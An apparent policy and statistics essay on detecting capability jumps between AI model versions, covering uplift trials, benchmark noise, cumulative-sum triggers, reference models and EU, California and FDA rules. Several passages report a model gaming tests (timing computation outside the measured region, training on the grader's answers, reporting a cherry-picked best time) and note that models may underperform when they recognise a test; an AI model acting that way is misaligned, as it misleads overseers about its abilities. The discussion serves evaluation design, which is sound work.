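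A trial comparing two versions of a model could avoid much of this. A change trigger needs only that comparison, so no one would have to work without AI, and developers who won't give up AI might well accept the older version for half their tasks.

Self-reports are cheaper to collect than measurements of uplift, and they usually give higher estimates. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the gap between felt and measured speed.

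Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview found a fourfold gain in productivity. This figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together instead of adding them and so limits the effect of a few very high ones. For example, answers of 2 and 8 give a mean of 4, not 5. In METR's first trial, the developers' estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 1.5. The same bias in Anthropic's survey would reduce the gain from fourfold to about 2.7, although there is no particular reason to expect the same bias from different people using much better tools.

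The larger problem for a change trigger is that Anthropic asked staff to compare Mythos Preview with having no AI at all, so their estimate includes what earlier models already contributed. If the same people had estimated a threefold increase for Opus 4.6, the new version's gain over it would have been a third. A separate survey asked 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

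Output records offer another check. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the code is strong. Like the survey, the estimate covers the combined effect of several generations of models.

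### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with the older version and 30% with the newer one. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and power. Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

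| Success with the older version | Success with the newer version | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |

Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were far lower, and they calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company trial with ten or twelve people per group can detect only very large differences in success rates.

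Studies can use fewer people if each person works under both conditions, so that differences in skill between people largely cancel out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) did this in a study of repairing software flaws, where each participant had 30 minutes for each of two tasks by hand and two with a model. This design suits short tasks but not an eight-week laboratory course, because people can't unlearn a skill before switching to the other model. Studies can also use fewer people by counting the steps each person completes, which yields more information than a single pass or fail but is a less direct measure of the final harm.

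### Cost and delay

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant. Three groups of 290 would cost nearly $11 million at that rate, though probably less in practice, because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

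The time these studies take is harder to reduce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session. Anthropic's test reports are dated May 28, 2026 for Opus 4.8, June 30 for Sonnet 5 and July 24 for Opus 5, and Mythos 5 came between the first and last of these. An eight-week trial that began on May 28 would have ended a day before Opus 5 came out, even with no time for planning or analysis. A company that made every release wait for such a trial would have to release far fewer models.

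### Rare trials and frequent quick tests

METR proposes running thorough trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick automated tests that companies run on every model. If a trial shows how much uplift goes with a certain score, testers could estimate the next version's uplift from its score alone.

The trials would be better suited to this role than to comparing neighbouring versions. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could detect a rise of that size from a starting success rate near 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If each trial included a group using the model from the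 previous trial, each comparison would span half a year of progress. The gain should then usually be larger, and the trial should need fewer participants to detect it. Adding another model is fairly cheap once a trial is under way.

The calibration is the weak part. Each trial gives only one point on the line between test scores and uplift, and even with 290 people per group, the measured uplift is uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction. Two such points a year are too few to estimate the slope of the line reliably. A version that jumps ahead will also score above the range the trials covered, so testers would have to extrapolate in the case the trigger is meant to catch.

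Expert judgement could fill the gaps, but its record isn't reassuring. In the biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They were wrong about the size of the effect on the main outcome and, judging by the few completions, about its direction too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asks specialists to convert scores on Cybench and another hacking benchmark into estimates of uplift, but leading models already solve all of Cybench, so its score can no longer rise with uplift.

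The trials could still improve the quick tests by showing where models fail to help people. An automated test of whether a model recommends the right materials would better predict the results of the next laboratory trial than another set of questions on which models already beat experts. Until several trials have confirmed that quick-test scores predict trial results, a jump in those scores is a reason to start a human trial and tighten safeguards in the meantime. A flat score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because people may have learned to use the model better.

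METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial finds a large uplift three months after release, the developer of a hosted model can still strengthen its filters or restrict access. A developer can't do either for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so a trial of that kind of model would have to come before release.

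## Telling a real gain from noise and setting the size that triggers review

Suppose the old version of a model solves 20 of 40 tasks and the new version solves 24. The score rises from 50% to 60%, and a rule that sets d at ten points would start a review. How likely is luck alone to produce a gain this large?

### Luck on a 40-task test

A model answers differently each time, so it may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. The 40 tasks are also only a sample of those the testers could have written, and another 40 might have suited the old version better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. Testers can average out prediction noise by repeating the test, but they need more tasks to reduce data noise.

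The simplest calculation treats the two versions as separate samples. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is then

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks. Here it comes to 11 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 22 points, so the true change could be anything from a 12-point fall to a 32-point rise.

This wastes information, because both versions took the same tasks and usually find the same ones hard. A paired comparison subtracts the old version's result from the new one's on each task and works with the differences. If their standard deviation is s, then

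SE = s/√n

With s at 0.3, the margin shrinks to 9 points, and the true gain is probably between 1 and 19. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because it gives a more precise estimate from the same test. Pairing requires task-by-task results for both versions, so outsiders who have only the two published percentages must use the wider margin.

A value of 0.3 is optimistic if each version tries each task only once. The same ten-point rise can come about in several ways:

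| Tasks only the new version solves | Tasks only the old version solves | s | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 9 points |
| 7 | 3 | 0.49 | 15 points |
| 10 | 6 | 0.62 | 19 points |

Wang compared large numbers of model pairs and found that s² is usually close to p(1 − p), which makes s about 0.5 for a model that scores 50%. With one attempt per task, a company should therefore expect roughly the middle row, where the margin is larger than the gain. Averaging several attempts at each task lowers s. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

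A test can reliably detect only gains larger than its margin of error. For an 80% chance of detection, a true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. On 40 tasks, that is 13 points when s is 0.3 and 22 points when s is 0.5. Detecting smaller gains takes a much larger test. By Miller's formula, a three-point gain requires 969 questions when s is a third.

Even the top row of the table is less convincing than it looks, because the two versions got different results on only four tasks. If each of those tasks had been equally likely to favour either version, all four would have favoured the same version one time in eight. The formula behind the 9-point margin also relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the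 true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

Related tasks cause a further error. If a test asks many questions about one passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may fail them all, so the questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. CyberGym draws an average of eight software flaws from each project, so it may have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 9-point margin, the real margin would be between 15 and 23 points.

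### Three completions in ten

Cyber ranges give much smaller samples because every run is long and expensive. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its first 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of 10.

If the two models were equally good, all three successes would fall to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten (120/1,140, a one-sided p of 0.1 on Fisher's exact test), so the result falls short of the usual 5% standard. Opus 4.6 may still be able to do the task despite scoring 0 in 10, because a model that finishes 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in 20 such series. The standard formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero for a score of zero. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which puts Mythos Preview's true rate between 11% and 60%.

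They also consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation. Assuming every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that Mythos Preview has the higher rate is about 95%. That is enough for a first alarm, though the size of the gain remains almost unknown.

More runs quickly make it easier to tell a real gain from noise. For example, six completions in 20 runs against none in 20 would give a p-value of 0.01. A finer score, such as the average number of steps completed, can also help.

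### When the test changes between versions

Repeating a test doesn't show whether a gain is real if something other than the model has changed. For example, a bug restricted how much text some models could take in, so Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 and replaced its old scores. Anthropic says the corrections didn't affect its earlier conclusions, but it also admits that oversights found late in the process had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities.

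Safeguards can move a score too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable's filters are stricter. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own results put them 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A five-point trigger would fire on a switch from one to the other. Refusals can also hide a gain. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because they refuse the tasks.

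Differences in the token budget and the number of runs are easier to miss. In AISI's published results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Scores were still rising with the budget, so comparing either model with Opus 4.5 means using the smaller budget, which limits both models' scores, or relying on only five Opus 4.5 runs.

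Grading errors can shrink the measured improvement even when they affect both versions, because neither version can gain on a task too faulty to solve. Anthropic dropped one set of short biology tasks from the Mythos Preview tests partly because it had come to doubt the task descriptions and the scoring program.

Picking the best of several results also adds bias. In one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them labelled as a "grind", in which it reran identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although its own notes gave the stable median as about 7.58. Testers can make a similar mistake. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any of several training snapshots. This is a sensible way to look for a model's upper limit, but it measures change poorly unless both versions get the same number of tries.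 If each score has a typical chance error of 4 points, the best of ten equally able snapshots will score about 6 points too high on average.

### Two models called Mythos Preview

A model's version sometimes changes without a change of name. AISI's April results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which never completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range. GPT-5.5 then finished The Last Ones as well, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models performed about equally well. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

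The companies in Anthropic's defensive programme had received a stronger checkpoint. AISI tested a newer one, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI ranks the two checkpoints separately on its hacking index. The early one is very close to GPT-5.5, while the April one is seven months ahead of the trend. People who saw no great lead over GPT-5.5 and people who saw a leap could therefore both be right, because they could be describing different checkpoints.

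The range results alone would hardly have settled whether the gain was real. A rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 has a one-sided p-value of 0.18, and a rise from 0 in 10 to 3 in 10 has one of 0.1. Combining the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.03, if the early checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower.

The problem came up again in November, when METR (2026) published its judgment that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. The findings date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Reports of such results need to identify the exact checkpoint, because readers can't tell from a product name whether testers examined the model that customers got.

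### Why both versions have to run again

In simplified form, a score is the sum of three parts:

score = ability + effect of the test conditions + chance

Subtracting an old score from a new one therefore gives

measured gain = real gain + change in conditions + chance

More tasks and more attempts reduce random noise, but not the error that comes from testing the two versions under different conditions. The surest way to remove that error is to run the old and new versions again together, with the same tasks, harness, token budget, grader and safeguards. A published score for the old model is a poor substitute, even when the same company produced it.

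Identical conditions can still favour one version, because a harness may suit one model better than another. Opus 4.6, for instance, more than doubled its speedup on the code-optimisation task with an experimental harness. Testers can guard against this by comparing the versions twice, once with a common setup and once with the best setup they can find for each. If the measured gains differ, it is safer to act on the larger one.

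The new version may have read test questions that appeared online after the old version's training, and it will keep that advantage however often testers rerun both versions. Unpublished tasks are the best defence. For one biology test, Anthropic used sequences that its partner Dyno Therapeutics had never published.

A new version can also cheat in ways that earlier ones didn't. Mythos Preview found two tricks that Anthropic hadn't seen in these tests before. In one task it moved the computation outside the part that the program timed, and in another it trained its forecasting model on the answers the grader used. Anthropic excluded the flagged attempts, and people checked every top score by hand. Otherwise the tricks would have counted as a gain in ability. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)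 complains that Anthropic has given little idea of how much recognising a test changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2.

### False alarms and missed jumps

Even under equal conditions, the rule can go wrong by chance. It can raise a false alarm, which starts a review of a version that hasn't really improved, or it can miss a jump and let an improved version through without review. Lowering the threshold d reduces missed jumps but increases false alarms, and reducing both requires a better measurement.

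The two mistakes have very different consequences. A needless review takes up staff time and may delay a release, and if it happens often, people stop taking alarms seriously. A company that misses a jump keeps relying on safety evidence that no longer describes its model. If missing a jump is 50 times as bad as doing a review, a review is worth doing whenever the chance of a real jump is above 2%. The ratio should be higher for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the company can't take the model back.

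The trigger d has to be lower than the gain it is meant to catch. Chance errors go both ways, so if the gain that matters is ten points and d is also ten, a version with a true gain of exactly ten points will measure below d about half the time and won't trigger review.

The rule also should not wait for a statistically significant gain, because a company that tested its models on fewer tasks would then have wider margins of error and face fewer reviews. It can instead require a review unless the results rule out a gain large enough to matter. A company with a noisy test then gets more reviews and has a reason to improve the test. With a limit of six months ahead of trend, such a rule would have required a review of Mythos Preview, for which Epoch AI's interval was 3 to 13 months, but not of GPT-5.5, for which it was 1 to 5 months.

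A company can check its false-alarm rate directly by running the reference model twice and comparing the results as if they came from different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test. The test is worth running because two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, a risk described in the paper that introduces *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results.

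Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reviews a version when any one of them shows a gain, it will review 64% of versions that haven't improved. The company should choose which tests can trigger a review before it sees the results, and set a lower false-alarm rate for each if there are many.

### A cheap test, then a fuller one

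A company can use more than one value of d. It can run a short test with a low limit on every version, accept many false alarms, and give a fuller test only to the versions that exceed the limit. Anthropic uses its capability index roughly like this, investigating the cause of a speedup only if the index shows one.

For example, the 40-task test with s at 0.3 has a standard error of 4.7 points. The company wants to catch true gains of ten points, so it sets the limit for this quick test at 2 points. With any higher result, it can't rule out a ten-point gain with 95% confidence (10 − 1.645 × 4.7 ≈ 2). The fuller test has 160 new tasks, which halves the standard error to 2.4 points, and its limit is 5 points, midway between no gain and a ten-point gain. Suppose ten of the next 100 versions have a true gain of ten points and the other 90 have none.

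| Rule | Jumps caught, of 10 | Needless reviews, of 90 | Fuller tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test only, limit 10 points | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Quick test only, limit 2 points | 9.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Fuller test for every version, limit 5 points | 9.8 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Quick test, then fuller test | 9.4 | 0.5 | 40 |

The two-stage rule catches almost as many jumps as giving every version the fuller test, but uses that test 60% less often. Using only the quick test with the low limit would send 40 versions to review, and three quarters of those reviews would find nothing.

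These figures depend on favourable assumptions. If s is 0.5, as Wang's results suggest for single attempts, the two-stage rule catches only 7.6 of the ten jumps and causes 3.7 needless reviews. The fuller test also needs new tasks, because a version that got lucky on the first 40 would keep some of that advantage if they were reused. Real gains also vary in size. A version with a true gain of five points has only a 37% chance of a review under this rule, so several such updates in a row could easily pass without review.

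A company should also publish its limits in advance. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this leaves less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in. If the limits include an early warning level, partial evidence is enough to call for closer testing, and the company has to justify not doing it. If there is only a final threshold, the company can use any gap in the evidence as a reason to say that the model hasn't crossed it.

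### The doubt about step changes

All of this assumes that the tasks measure the ability that matters. Mowshowitz questioned that assumption in November 2026 after reading Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what number would have shown that it had. Mowshowitz also expected some future model to bring a step change, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

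Publishing d beforehand would answer the question about the number, but the doubt about the method is harder to resolve. If a project needs several abilities at once, successive models can save experts more and more time while the project remains infeasible, until one last improvement makes it feasible. That improvement might raise an average score very little, and lowering d or adding more tasks would not make it stand out.

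The best response is probably to test the obstacles separately. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 still overestimates how new its ideas are and cites papers that are only superficially relevant. A company could track failures like these on a separate scale and run the fuller test after even a modest improvement. This would work only for obstacles its experts have already recognised.

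## Stopping small updates from adding up to an unreviewed gain

Every update in a series can be too small to trigger a review, even though the series as a whole makes a model much stronger. Suppose a company fully reviews a model that scores 150 on a general index, then releases an update every month for a year. Each update scores 2 points higher than the last, so the final version scores 174. A gain of 10 points triggers a review. Assume for now that the scores contain no error.

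| Update | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over last reviewed model | Gain over a trend of 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 158 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 160 | 2 | 10 (review) | 0 |
| 6 | 162 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 170 | 2 | 10 (review) | 0 |
| 12 | 174 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If each version is compared only with its predecessor, a series of updates that are each below the threshold never triggers a review, however long the series gets. Twelve updates of 9.9 points each would pass without review, for a total gain of almost 119 points.

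Comparing each update with the last reviewed model triggers a review at the fifth update and again at the tenth. If every review happens before release, customers never get a version 10 or more points above the last reviewed one.

The trend already includes a gain of 2 points a month, so no update exceeds it. That is fine for a trigger meant to detect surprises, but by December the safety evidence from the original review comes from a model 24 points weaker than the one on sale. If the trend predicted only 1 point a month, the excess would reach 10 points at the tenth update, provided the company had fixed the trend in advance. If the company refits the trend after each release, the predicted pace gradually rises to match the actual one.

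### When the reference may move

How well a comparison with the last reviewed model works depends on what counts as a review. Suppose the company runs a quick check every three months and then uses the checked version as the new reference. The third update is 6 points above the original, so it passes. The sixth, ninth and twelfth updates also pass, because each is only 6 points above the last checked version. After a year the model is 24 points stronger but has not had a second full review, because it was again compared only with recent predecessors, this time three months apart instead of one.

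The reference should therefore move only after a full review that finds the risk acceptable, and only to the exact version that the reviewers examined. If the company releases the sixth update while the fifth is under review, the new reference is the fifth, and the sixth is already 2 points above it.

The review also has to examine the new version's risks directly. If reviewers call a version safe because it is only slightly more capable than the last one, they are relying on the old evidence, and ten such reviews in a row would all rely on that same evidence. Anthropic's current clause lets the reference point move with any published risk analysis, so its protection against drift depends on how thoroughly each analysis examines the risks afresh.

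The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) handles this fairly well. A model counts as a "safe reference model" for one risk at a time, so it can be the reference for biological weapons but not for hacking. A reference model normally needs a full assessment, so on a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of that assessment because it resembled the reference can't become the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The weakness is that models on the market before the code came out can serve as references without a full assessment, though this matters less and less because the best current models are so far beyond them.

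### Deadlines, caps and running totals

A deadline for the next full review catches changes that the score misses, such as a new skill that no benchmark in the index covers. It also catches slow drift. If each monthly update added 1 point instead of 2, the 10-point trigger would not require a review until the tenth month, but a six-month limit would require one in the sixth. Six months is still a long time when progress is fast. If the leading models' time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would more than triple between reviews.

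The EU code sets such a limit by requiring developers to send the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Developers can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model, or if a more capable model will reach the market within a month.

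Read literally, the last exception might let a company that releases a slightly better version every month postpone the report indefinitely. The code tells developers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which should rule this out, but a clearer rule would allow the exception only once between full assessments.

A cap on total post-training is based on the computation used. If each monthly update uses 1% of the computation of the original training run, a 5% cap triggers a review at the fifth update. The company can calculate the total before testing the model, and the total doesn't depend on the quality of the benchmarks. But computation is a weak guide to what post-training achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning adds little to that compute.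 Any cap loose enough to be practical could let a very large gain through, so it is useful only as a backstop. Limits on months of accumulated fine-tuning, which Anthropic once used, have the same weakness.

A cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total of the gains. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a machine can drift out of adjustment too slowly for any single measurement to reveal it. For model updates, the rule is

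S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gain − k)

The running total, S, starts at 0. Each update adds its gain minus a small allowance, k, and a review starts when S rises above a threshold, h. With k at 0.5 and h at 10, every 2-point update adds 1.5, so S is 9 after the sixth update and 10.5 after the seventh, which starts a review. S returns to 0 only once the full review is complete.

The allowance keeps trivial gains from accumulating, but it also creates a loophole. If k comes off every update, the company can divide each 2-point update into four weekly updates of 0.5 points. Each then adds nothing to S, and the model gains 24 points without an alarm. Charging the allowance by the month instead of by the update closes the loophole:

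| Updates over a year | Last reviewed model, 10 points | Six-month limit | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 per update | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 updates of 2 points | Months 5 and 10 | Months 6 and 12 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| 48 updates of 0.5 points | Months 5 and 10 | Months 6 and 12 | Never | Month 7 |
| 12 updates of 1 point | Month 10 | Months 6 and 12 | Never | Never |

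The table shows each rule used alone. In this example, the cumulative sum adds nothing to a direct comparison with the last reviewed model, but it is more useful for improving a trigger based on a trend. A fixed trend lets a company offset a sudden gain against earlier slow months. After six months without progress, the invented company is 12 points behind its trend. A gain of 20 points in the seventh month then puts it only 6 points ahead, which isn't enough to start a review. A cumulative sum with k at 2 points a month stays at 0 during the slow period, because S can't go below 0, and then jumps to 18.

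That same feature can cause false alarms. If the company releases a cheap model that scores 20 points lower and then goes back to updating its main model, the return to the old level looks like a gain of 20 points. Each product line therefore needs its own total.

### Measuring against a stored model

Real scores contain errors, and a running total collects them. In the earlier 40-task example, a paired comparison of two versions had a standard error of 4.7 points. If the company runs a fresh comparison for each update, with new attempts and new tasks, the errors are independent, and the standard error of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps:

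SE = 4.7 × √n

After twelve updates, the standard error of the summed gains is 16.3 points, so the 95% margin is 32 points either way, which is more than the whole 24-point gain. Comparing the twelfth update directly with the stored original gives a standard error of 4.7 points and a margin of 9. The direct comparison may be less precise in practice, because versions far apart get different results on more of the tasks. But even if the standard deviation of the per-task differences rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the margin is only about 15 points.

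Measuring directly against the stored model also causes fewer false alarms. If the updates brought no improvement at all, errors of this size would still make the cumulative-sum rule, with k at 0.5 and h at 10, raise an alarm about once every 14 updates, by a standard approximation. A 10-point trigger measured directly against the stored model would raise one about once every 60 updates.

Consistent errors distort a running total more than random errors do, because they don't cancel out. If every comparison understates the gain by half a point, the sum of twelve comparisons understates it by 6 points, while one direct comparison of the first and last versions understates it by half a point.

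A company could avoid the growing error by measuring each version once and reusing its score in the next comparison. The intermediate scores then cancel, so the steps add up to the last score minus the first. But those two scores come from tests a year apart, possibly under different conditions, so the company still has to run both versions again. It therefore needs a working copy of the reference model.

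To retest the last fully reviewed model as a reference, the company has to keep its weights, settings, harness and test tasks together, with the old software they depend on. The EU code asks developers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but a company can't rerun a model from documentation alone. The company also needs tests that suit both the reference and the new model. These are easier to find when full reviews are frequent, because the reference is then never far behind the new model.

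### Tools, internal versions and split releases

Testing two models under equal conditions is the right way to measure a change in the weights, but it can hide gains from other parts of the system. Suppose the reviewed model scored 150 with the harness available at the time. A year later, the company has a better harness, and the old weights score 156 with it while the new weights score 160. The gain under equal conditions is 4 points, but customers now have a system that scores 10 points higher than the one in the safety review.

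A company therefore needs to compare the old and new weights in the same harness to find out what training achieved, and to compare the current system with the system as reviewed to find out whether the old evidence still applies. The trigger should use the second comparison.

Someone also has to run the test when only the tools have changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, calls for quick tests at every doubling of effective compute and after every phase of post-training, but also before the developer gives the model new tools, gives new teams access to it, or uses it for important internal operations. METR compiled the document mainly from legal requirements and doesn't present it as its own recommendation.

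The list includes access for new teams because a company can accumulate gains without releasing anything. If the invented company used the first eleven updates only internally, a trigger tied to public release would not apply until the twelfth. By then, staff would have worked for a month with a model 22 points above the reviewed one, and might have used it to write code for its successor. Applying the trigger to first use, whether internal or external, would cover these gains too.

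Limited tests with outsiders are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how companies test unreleased versions by sending them some users' requests, entering them in public leaderboards or offering private previews to selected customers. CERRE warns that regulating every such test as a release would be very burdensome, but that a broad exemption could undermine the law. Exempting only tests that stay within set limits on length and number of users would be a reasonable compromise.

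A trigger can also influence how a company schedules its releases. If a review delays a release by a month, a company with a 12-point improvement has a reason to split it into two 6-point updates. Under a predecessor rule, neither update triggers a review. Under a last-reviewed rule, the second does, because it brings the total gain to 12 points. The company can still put off the review by stopping at 9 points, but that also holds back part of the improvement, which is roughly what the rule is for. Splitting can even help safety, since problems with the first update may show up before the second is released.

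### How the law treats modified models

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets no threshold for "substantially", but requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification counts as substantial.

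The law also doesn't specify which earlier version a new one should be compared with. If the invented company's framework says to compare each version with its predecessor, the company could release all twelve updates without a new report, but if it says to compare them with the last version that had a report, the fifth and tenth updates need one. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. Writing a 10-point trigger into the framework would make that trigger enforceable, which gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague.

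Other parts of the law do deal with accumulation. Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total that brings a model under the law. Because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, a separate rule covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

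The EU code relies more on the developer's safety argument. A developer has to update its report when it has reason to believe a change has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. For deliberate changes, it must finish the update and a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Twelve small updates might each seem immaterial, but the six-month deadline would still apply. The exception for unchanged models wouldn't apply to the invented company, because its model changes every month. The similarly-safe exception shouldn't apply either, because it allows only minor increases over the reference, and by June the gain is 12 points.

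Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that this threshold is high enough to exempt most companies that fine-tune models, and that those above it need to document only their modification. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine since August 2026.

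The one-third rule is a very weak way of catching capability gains. A company that uses 1% of the original compute in each round of fine-tuning would need 34 rounds to pass a third, even if regulators added the rounds together, which the FAQ doesn't mention. One such round could still make the model much more capable. The rule makes more sense as a way of deciding who has to do the paperwork, because it leaves the original developer responsible for the original model.

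The EU has a third test, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. CERRE explains that a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check against the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four linked AI systems. One vendor updates the system that rates patients' risk before surgery, as its approved plan allows. The ratings become more accurate, but a second system uses them to set its alarm levels and may now work worse, although nobody has changed it. None of the four systems has had a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. Adding up each system's own changes wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to test the systems together.

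A transitional rule in the EU AI Act gives companies another reason to keep changes small. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the requirements for most high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could avoid the requirements for years by making a series of changes that are each too small to count as significant, unless regulators judge them together.

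### Modified medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with accumulated change in medical devices for decades. A manufacturer must submit a notification, known as a 510(k), before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or with a major change in its intended use. The 510(k) must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For smaller changes, the manufacturer records its reasoning and goes ahead.

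The FDA saw early on that small changes could add up, and its guidance from the 1990s told manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version the FDA had most recently cleared, however many changes they had made since (the last-reviewed rule). Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary of a later version of that guidance, adds that manufacturers should assess several changes both separately and together. If only one change requires a notification, they can introduce the others straight away, as long as the others don't depend on it.

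One of the system's two well-known weaknesses is that the manufacturer decides whether a change is significant. In 2010, Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass into the small intestine, after concluding that it didn't need a new clearance. The FDA later disagreed. By then, investigators had linked the model, which was hard to clean, to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections in hospitals. The agency cleared a revised design in January 2016.

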